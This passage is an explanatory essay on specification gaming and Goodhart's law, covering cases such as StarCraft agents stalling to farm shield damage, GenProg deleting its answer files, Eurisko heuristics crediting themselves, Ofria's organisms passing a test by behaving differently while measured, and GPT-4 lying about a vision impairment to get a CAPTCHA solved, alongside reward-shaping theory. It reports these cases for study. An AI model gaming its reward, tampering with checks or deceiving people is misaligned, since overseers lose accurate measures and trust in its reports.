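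In StarCraft II, a strategy game, a similar loop appeared in battles between small armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a widely used test of cooperation in which each learning agent controls one unit. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. The test offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but its default is a shaped reward, which *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out for each step as

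R = health removed from enemies + 10 × enemies killed + 200 if the battle is won

For units with shields, shield damage also counts. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the test, the reward is then divided by the total health, shields and bonuses available and multiplied by 20, so a complete victory should earn 20.

Units in one of the game's armies, the Protoss, have shields that grow back after a period without damage. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the test's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly passing up chances to kill Protoss units, letting the shields recover and then damaging them again.

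Suppose there are three enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield. A complete victory normally earns 450 points for damage, 30 for kills and 200 for winning, or 680 in total. If the agents leave the last enemy alive and strip its regrown shield four times, they earn another 200 points, as much as the bonus for winning, which they can still collect by killing it afterwards. On a scale where 680 points count as 20, this battle's 880 points count as about 25.9.

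Dharna and colleagues report that a patch later closed this loophole, though *SMAClite* still warned that regrowth can push the total above 20. Shields can also regrow during an ordinary fight, so a total above 20 doesn't prove that agents are stalling. Comparing the reward with the share of battles won is a better check, because an agent that stalls until time runs out collects plenty of reward but doesn't win.

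### Charging for the way back

The bicycle's reward rule rewarded moving closer but gave no penalty for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to add rewards for progress without creating such loops. Klassen illustrates their idea with a row of five positions, ending at the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the final move into the goal, which gives 100. Going straight from the first position to the goal therefore gives a total of 100 − 3 = 97.

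To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 points every time the agent makes one of the first three moves to the right. Each of these moves now earns a net 2 points, while a move to the left still loses 1. Stepping right and then left earns 1 point and leaves the agent where it started. With no discounting, the agent can raise its total without limit by going back and forth.

The remedy is to give each position a number, called its potential, and make the bonus for each move equal to the change in potential. In Klassen's example, the first four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move to the right still earns 2, but a move to the left now loses 1 + 3 = 4. Stepping right and then left loses 2 in total, the same as with no bonus.

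In general, let Φ(s) be the potential of state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that any policy that is best with the added reward F is also best without it, and vice versa. The designer may choose any potentials. The proof can take the form of adding up F over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

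[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does every later pair. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The added reward therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, whether the policy goes to the goal or round in circles. Because the differences in return between policies stay the same, this preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies as well as which policies are optimal.

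For the bicycle, the potential could be 1,000 minus the distance to the goal in metres. The potential is 0 at the start and 1,000 at the goal. With no discounting, the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre closer and loses 1 for each metre further away, so a lap that earned 40 points under the old rule now earns nothing.

With discounting, the formula also gives the bicycle a negative reward for waiting. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the bicycle stops 200 metres from the goal, where the potential is 800. Each step it waits there earns 0.99 × 800 − 800 = −8. The discounted sum of these penalties over all future steps exactly cancels what the bicycle gained on the way there.

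The same change would work in StarCraft, where the potential could be the negative of the enemies' total health and shields. Agents would still earn points for damage, but they would lose points as enemy shields recharged. The bonus for winning could stay the same.

Rewarding the agent at every step for its present position does not give the same protection. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a comparison on simulated walking robots, distinguishes this from rewarding improvement in position. If a robot earns a point at every step it spends near the goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode, its best policy may be to stand still just outside the goal.

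### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding the bonus makes a worse policy earn the most reward. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a given task.

In Klassen's row of positions, suppose the designer adds 1 point instead of 3 for moving right and adds no penalty for moving left. The bonus is not potential-based, because stepping right and then left collects 1 point of bonus and returns the agent to the same place. But the original task subtracts 2 points for the two moves, so the round trip still loses 1 point overall, and the agent does best to go straight to the goal. If the task subtracted only 0.25 points per move, the round trip would gain 0.5 points, and the agent would do better to keep repeating it.

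A designer who knows how a task works can therefore use bonuses that the theorem does not cover. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who doesn't know the task well, or expects to reuse the bonus elsewhere, has more reason to stick to potential-based bonuses, since their safety does not depend on what each action does.

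### Choosing the potentials

Although any potentials leave the best policy unchanged, some help much more than others. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is the return the best policy would get from there. The agent would then need to look only one step ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward would be the best one. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, so designers have to estimate them.

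Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and the goal was in the opposite corner from the start. A move went in the chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an agent heading for the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. At 8 squares away, the potential was −10.

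A second grid had four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag collected. Because the state included the number collected so far, the agent could not earn the same increase again by returning to an old flag. A reward for targets along a racecourse would need the same kind of memory.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns the policy that is best in the long run, but training may stop long before finding it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common learning methods, an agent given potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that gets no added reward but starts with suitably chosen guesses about how good each action is.

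A misleading potential is therefore a misleading first guess. Suppose a goal lies just behind a long wall, and the potential depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. The first guesses lead the agent towards the wall. With enough exploration, it will learn that the way round begins by moving away from the goal. If computing time runs out first, the trained agent may still head for the wall, even though the potential didn't change the best policy.

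Tasks that end need extra care (Grześ, 2017). The telescoping sum over T steps leaves γᵀΦ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state. This term disappears when the run continues for ever, but it may be large when an episode ends after a few steps. If different policies end in states with different potentials, the bonus no longer changes all their returns by the same amount.

The bicycle's episodes can end in a fall as well as at the goal. If the bicycle falls 200 metres from the goal, then, ignoring discounting, it has earned 800 points for its progress and loses only 1 for falling, so it scores far higher than one that stays upright near the start. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 at every ending. The bicycle then loses another 800 points when it falls, which cancels its progress rewards. Reaching the goal also cancels the progress rewards, so the designer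 needs to add a separate reward for arriving.

The designer adds shaping to that separate reward, called the base reward, and the theorem does not correct flaws in it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. But OpenAI trained the boat on the score alone, so there was no separate reward for finishing to preserve. If OpenAI had replaced the score with a potential-based reward for progress along the course, with the potential set to 0 at every ending, all policies would have had the same return, and the boat would have had no reason to prefer racing to circling.

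In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small task that shows what happens when the base reward is wrong. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and one bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug. The true objective is to deliver dirt to the bin, but the base reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares without visible dirt, so it counts covered patches as clean.

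Osei added potential-based rewards for approaching the nearest dirt, or the bin when the robot was carrying something. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor, but it had used the rug twice and delivered nothing. In a separate check on 20 layouts, a hand-written program that always delivered the dirt averaged 23.9 on the sensor, while one that always covered it scored 24. The shaping rewards had guided the robot towards the dirt, but taking the dirt to the bin earned no more on the sensor than covering it. Osei designed the loophole deliberately and trained on a single layout, so the experiment can't show how common such failures are.

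## What happens when the score measures the wrong thing?

A reward function that measures the wrong quantity can fail without being exploited repeatedly. The sensor on Osei's cleaning robot counted a rug as a clean floor, so the reward was wrong the first time the robot earned it. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, had to collect the same points repeatedly to exploit its reward.

### Measuring from the wrong point

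In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm never learned the task when the only reward was 1 for a finished stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for earlier steps, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they thought could happen only if the arm was holding it.

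While designing the rewards, the researchers saw the arm flip the brick over instead of grasping it. They explain that the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as its bottom face. Turning a brick upside down raises its bottom face by about the height of the brick, even though the gripper isn't holding it. The brick's centre would have stayed at almost the same height, so the flip would have earned little reward if the height had been measured there.

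Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller rule for the finished stack, that the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Popov and colleagues also had to fix other faults. One version of the arm did not stack the brick, because doing so meant losing the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. The finished arm stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

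A similar mistake appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use evolutionary search. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and his first fitness function measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and raised the score nearly tenfold.

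The first rule didn't account for the creature's starting height. The second tracked a single block, even after another part of the body had become the lowest. Both tricks would have scored poorly if the rule had measured the height of the whole body's lowest point at each moment, since a tower's base stays on the ground and a toppling creature's head comes down as its foot goes up.

### Points instead of progress

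To win NetHack, a player must go down through more than 50 dungeon levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Players call this ascending. The game also awards points for smaller things such as killing monsters and collecting gold. A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, ranked programs by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

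The score was a reasonable choice. People averaged 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000 winning games, far above anything the programs reached. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with a low score.

People wrote the top three programs by hand, and the organisers' report, by Hambro and colleagues, describes keeping a program near the surface as an "intentional restriction". Dharna and colleagues say instead that the high-scoring agents that stayed on the early levels had learned to camp there. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, was built to stay on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descend quickly, but it often failed to get that far. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports that the bot's 3,402 games fell into two groups. In one group, the bot spent a very large number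 of turns on the first level and never went much deeper.

The median helps explain why the programmers kept their characters near the surface. The competition rotated the starting character, and some characters, such as the tourist and the healer, are much weaker than others. Raising a strong character's score from 30,000 to 60,000 doesn't change the median, but keeping weak characters alive a little longer can raise it. Staying near the surface protected the weak characters from dangerous monsters. It probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. AutoAscend's median was 5,300 points, which the organisers call just above a beginner's score.

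Agents that did learn from the score behaved differently in an earlier study. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), those playing a monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. The researchers already doubted that the score was a sufficient reward for learning to win. Researchers still train agents on the score, but some no longer judge the result by it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) rewards its agent with changes in score but uses a separate measure of progress through the game as its main result. The agent's incentives stay the same, but the separate measure shows when score and progress diverge.

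### Watching the flowers

Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, wanted it to explore. He told Dharna and colleagues that his first reward function stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step, the program compared the current screen with the stored ones. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen.

The agent soon left the room where the game starts, as Whidden had hoped. Then it stopped in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers and other characters walking about. It kept earning rewards there because the moving parts combined into new screens. If the water had eight animation frames, the flowers had four, and two characters could each stand in ten places, the agent could see 8 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 3,200 different screens without moving.

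Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, but the formula measured how new the pictures on the screen were. He fixed this by raising the amount by which a screen had to differ from the stored ones, after which the agent explored the rest of the map. If this threshold is too high, a new cave may not count as new because it looks much like an earlier one. Dharna and colleagues suggest, as another possible remedy, telling the agent only that flowers are present and not what they look like at each moment. They warn that the agent might then find some other endless source of novelty in the new description.

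### Candidates that could reach the test

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. Its fitness function is the number of tests a candidate program passes. This often works, but Lehman and colleagues describe three occasions when it didn't.

In the first, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

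In the second case, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. In the third case, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. The researchers dealt with such cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

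Charles Ofria needed several attempts to fix a similar problem. He was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutation, and he wanted to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

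Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. The next organisms to succeed were ones that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

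Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, is an older example. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting ideas, and it could write new ones. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when it helped produce something valuable. By Lenat's own account, one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. The score was meant to measure contribution but actually depended on a list that any heuristic could edit. Heuristics could also change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he put a small part of the program where they could not modify it.

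### Is the score at fault, or the environment?

The deleted files and the empty list need different fixes. A better test would have caught the empty list. In the case of the deleted files, comparing the output with the correct answers was a sensible measure, but candidates should not have been able to delete those answers. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by this difference. In one group, the agent stays within the rules of its environment and the score rewards the wrong thing. In the other, the score may be reasonable, but a bug or a missing restriction lets the agent avoid the challenge.

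The StarCraft II battles from the last section are an example of the second kind. Jakob Foerster, another of the test's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without the shaped reward, in which agents were rewarded only for the result of the battle. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the games, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft II's built-in computer player took control, and it was fairly good and won battles for them.

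In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, the reward measured exactly what the test was for, winning battles. The designers had also taken some care to keep the game's own software from doing the agents' work. For instance, agents can order an attack only on enemies within shooting range, which limits their use of a built-in command that makes units advance on distant enemies and attack them. But the designers had overlooked the edge of the field, where the built-in player could take over, and they changed how the boundary worked to prevent this.

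The designers could have left the boundary alone and subtracted points whenever the built-in player took control. Dharna and colleagues say they would then have counted the same behaviour as a fault in the reward, and they call the line between the two groups "fuzzy". The true objective was for the learning agents to win by their own decisions. A designer can write the requirement that agents make their own decisions into the reward or build it into the environment.

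A boundary that never hands over control is a safer repair than a penalty for leaving the field, because it works whatever the rewards and win rates are. The penalty has to be larger than the advantage of leaving, which depends on how often the agents win. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the built-in player wins 90 per cent of battles, and the learning agents win 60 per cent. Leaving is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and staying is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the penalty has to exceed 0.6. Early in training, when the agents might win only 10 per cent of their battles, it would have to exceed 1.6.

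Researchers sometimes change both the environment and the reward function. In the first version of a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the play area had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

Karl Sims's evolved creatures are harder to place in either group. In 1994, he wanted creatures that could walk, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims still scored speed, but he let each creature fall and settle before he began measuring. This could count as a change to the environment, because the starting position is different, or to the score, because the first part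 of the run is no longer scored.

### When a surprise is a discovery

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit (a move diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some onlookers wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players have since studied its ideas and improved their own play.

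Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Dharna and colleagues also argue that a single process produces both. An optimiser keeps whatever scores well, whether or not people would normally do it. If designers had penalised every departure from human practice, the brick might have stayed the right way up, but AlphaGo would not have played move 37.

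These two examples are still easy to judge. In Go, the rules define winning, so there is no gap between the score and the goal, and a legal move that leads to a win has achieved the goal, however odd it looks. In the stacking task, we can judge success without relying on the score that the optimiser pushed up, because a brick lying upside down on the table is not part of a stack.

Oddness alone is a poor sign that a solution exploits a flaw in the score. Babak Hodjat used an evolutionary system to learn a rule for forwarding one of several input signals, and it returned a solution that seemed too short to be correct. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran the solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. The solution used the order in which the software evaluated its rules, so it needed fewer of them. In another project, evolution designed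 a lens system that beat two earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to specify a maximum.

A valid solution is harder to tell from an exploit when the researchers have no settled idea of what they want. One project searched for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk at every level of foot contact, including none. The team had assumed that zero contact was impossible, but the simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among unexpected but valid solutions. Years later, another team removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid's run when it fell, and searched for varied ways of moving. The humanoid dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the floor. Dharna and colleagues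 list this under exploited weaknesses in the environment, although the team had removed the rule to see what would happen. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections.

### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy?

If the same search can yield either result, using a proxy can't be the whole problem. Neth (2026) makes this point from philosophy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Since people often can't avoid using proxies, Neth asks under what conditions maximising one leads to bad outcomes.

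In Neth's example, someone cares equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources impose the constraint

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Beauty (y) is hard to measure, so this person maximises happiness (x) alone. Any resources still going to beauty could produce a little more happiness, so y falls to 0 and x rises to about 4.25. The true value, x + y, is then also about 4.25. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with x and y both at about 3.32.

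Whether the proxy did harm depends on the starting point. From x = y = 3, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, even with beauty completely neglected.

Neth turns this into two conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if the best possible outcome keeps at least one of the neglected features above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. The second, Actual Balance, is stronger. It holds if some neglected feature is above its lowest level today, and every possible outcome with that feature at its lowest is worse than today's situation. Fully maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. In the example, the first condition holds from both starting points, and the second holds only from x = y = 3.

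The same comparison helps with the robots and programs. The robot that flipped the brick failed to produce the stack its designers wanted, but it left them no worse off than if they had kept the arm switched off. The program that deleted the target files left its users with less than they had before. Neth's results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins. The stronger condition may also be difficult to check, because it depends on features that nobody is measuring.

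### How far to trust the stories

Most cases in this section come from collections of stories chosen because they were surprising. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a 2018 post that introduced a widely used master list, invited examples of behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a suboptimal solution. A Tetris program that clears lines one at a time and gets a mediocre score would not qualify, even though its fitness function was just as wrong. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe".

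None of these collections counts the projects in which a hand-written reward worked or failed in an unremarkable way, so the length of a list can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail. The collections can still show that a type of fault occurs and how it works. A designer who has read about the deleted files has a good reason to make the answer files read-only, even if such deletions are rare.

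Stories also change as people repeat them, as the one about the paused Tetris game did. Krakovna and colleagues' short version of the brick story leaves out that the flip was one of several faults the researchers met while designing the reward, and that the finished arm succeeded. In 2023, the press reported that the language model GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to them about being a robot. Dharna and colleagues went back to the testers' own report and found that the testers had suggested hiring someone and supplied the account, and that one of them had typed the messages and clicked the links. The model did come up with the lie that it had a vision impairment.

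*AI Finds A Way*, a collection by Dharna and colleagues, was partly an attempt to correct such errors. They class 16 of its 26 anecdotes as new. Most of these are first-hand accounts from the researchers involved, including those about the Pokémon flowers and the StarCraft boundary. The other ten come from published papers, interviews and posts, and Dharna and colleagues contacted the researchers about only some of them. Even a first-hand account relies on one person's memory, often of an experiment that nobody wrote up because it had gone wrong. The paper also uses the NetHack story as an introductory example, outside the 26, and says that agents "learned" to camp, although the competition bots that did this were hand-written.

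## Why does a measure that tracks the goal stop tracking it when optimised?

Many of the scores described so far were reasonable guides to what people wanted until a search optimised them. Among people trying to win a CoastRunners race, those who had hit more targets had probably driven further along the course. The boat in the lagoon hit many targets without making progress along the course. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant proposed that the link between a measure and a goal can break in at least four ways, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes these in more detail. Some only make the result disappointing, while others can leave people worse off than if they had not optimised at all.

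### Four ways for the link to break

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so a very high proxy score probably reflects both a good result and a lucky error. Suppose a designer rewards walking robots for the distance they cover in one test run. The robot that goes furthest is probably a good walker that also had a lucky run, so it will probably do worse next time.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values of the proxy. Karl Sims, for example, scored simulated creatures on speed. A higher speed means better walking among creatures that walk, but not among tall ones that fall over. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The designer may have used an overly simple formula that is accurate only near the cases they had seen, or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads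 too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

In causal Goodhart, an action changes the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that can make the office seem clean by closing its eyes. Cleaning normally reduces the mess the robot sees, but closing its eyes changes only what it sees. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a similar case for text, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. An action can also break a link that the designer fully understood. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone builds so many windmills in a windy place that the wind slows down.

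In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with a different goal exploits the proxy. Suppose a news app gives its recommendation program one point for every click. Clicks may be a fair guide to interest at first, but publishers who want visitors will write headlines that attract clicks regardless of the article's quality.

Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, in which one process produces candidates and another keeps those with high scores. Causal failures also need an action that affects the proxy, but the action doesn't have to be clever. For example, random changes and selection produced the program that deleted GenProg's answer files.

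Only adversarial failures need a second party with its own goal, and even that party may not need to be intelligent. Natural selection favoured fast copying among Charles Ofria's digital organisms, and some passed his test by not copying while it ran, though they knew nothing about it. This case fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition only loosely, because the definition describes an agent who knows how the designer will select.

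*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failures don't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because the Bank of England's relationship broke down after banks and borrowers changed their behaviour, whereas a robot's lucky test run involves no such change. But regressional failure occurs whenever a proxy is imperfect, so it is a useful baseline for judging the other kinds of failure.

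### The best of a thousand

Suppose the goal and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is their sum. A search produces 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score is on average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The goal and the error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of this, and the winner scores about 2.3 on the goal.

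A designer who assumed the proxy score equalled the goal value would expect 4.6 but get 2.3. That is still much better than a candidate picked at random, which scores 0 on average. Selecting on the goal directly would have found a candidate worth about 3.24, roughly 0.9 more than selecting on the proxy. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 on the goal, so both the goal value and the gap between the two scores are larger than before.

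*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, with Bayesian statistics. If the designer knows how much the goal and the error vary, the best forecast of a candidate's true value is

average true value + [goal variance ÷ (goal variance + error variance)] × (score − average true value)

Here the fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), so the designer should halve every score. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because the same candidate still has the highest score.

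The correction does change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopaedia article, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest estimate among the five bad actions averages about $96, and choosing the action with the highest estimate overall picks a bad one about nine times in ten.

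The true values in this example average −$5, with a standard deviation of $15. For an unreliable estimate of $96, the fraction in the formula is 15² ÷ (15² + 100²), or about 0.02, so the corrected value is about −$3. A reliable estimate of $12 stays at about $12. The designer would now choose well if they knew which estimates were unreliable.

Decision analysts call this tendency to pick overestimated options the optimizer's curse. It generalises the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. A strong search for high values of a proxy tends to find options where the proxy overstates the goal, because such options are more common among those with high scores. Searching more options also gives more chances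 to find a large overstatement.

Arbital adds that no one had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. Garrabrant's observation about bell curves shows why those conditions are needed, since choosing the candidate with the highest proxy was still the best strategy in the example with 1,000 candidates.

### Rare but very large errors

One of these conditions is the shape of the error. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are robots in a simulator that also has a bug. One robot in 10,000 triggers the bug, however well it walks, and gets a random bonus of up to a million points. If any robot triggers the bug, the one with the biggest bonus almost certainly wins, and on average it walks no better than the others.

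| Candidates searched | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Winner's average score on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Enlarging the search improves results at first, but enlarging it further reverses those gains. Someone who tested the reward on 100 robots would probably never see the bug.

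*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a proxy can depend on how rare large errors are. It models optimisation as accepting only candidates whose proxy value is above a threshold, then raising the threshold. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of larger and larger values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value among accepted candidates eventually falls back to the average among all candidates. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a bell curve, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit.

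The first outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, is on average only as bad as choosing at random. An independent error can't make the average result worse than that, because doing better on the goal never makes a candidate less likely to be above the threshold.

Errors that depend on the goal can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the worst candidates are the most likely to have huge positive errors. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet raising the threshold eventually makes the average goal fall without limit.

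El-Mhamdi and Hoang also calculated how strict selection can be before it becomes harmful. In some of their heavy-tailed cases, the limit is reached when the fraction of candidates kept falls to about the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures do not apply to bell curves, and in another of their heavy-tailed cases selection can be much stricter before it does harm.

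The correlation between the measure and the goal among the top candidates can also fall without harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) showed that when the goal and the error follow bell curves, this correlation shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even if the error depends on the goal. The average goal value still keeps rising, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The measure is no longer a good one in Strathern's sense, because it is little help in choosing the best of the top candidates, but a higher threshold still gives better results.

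### When more stops being better

In the next example there is no random error at all. A delivery robot earns a reward of x for travelling at speed x. Faster deliveries are more valuable, but the robot also spills more as it speeds up, so the goal is

x − x²/20

| Speed, which is also the proxy | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 30 | −15 |

The proxy and the goal rise together until the speed x reaches 10. The goal then falls, and at 20 it is back to zero, the same as if the robot had stayed still. Above 20, the robot does more harm than good. A designer who tested the robot only at speeds up to 1 would have seen an almost perfect match, because the missing term is at most 0.05 there. This is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a formula that is too simple.

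In the bell-curve example, the candidate with the highest proxy was always the best bet, and a larger search always helped. Here the designer should stop at 10, but can't tell that from the proxy. Halving the scores would not help, because the fastest robot would still come first. *Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian reasoning can handle extremal failures in principle, but only if the designer's beliefs reflect the possible risks well enough. A designer who never thought of spilling would have no reason to expect trouble at high speeds.

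The causal and adversarial mechanisms can also cause anything from no harm to great harm. A robot that closes its eyes leaves the office as dirty as before. But in a well-known and possibly untrue story from colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant retell, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

### A small error can move the maximum

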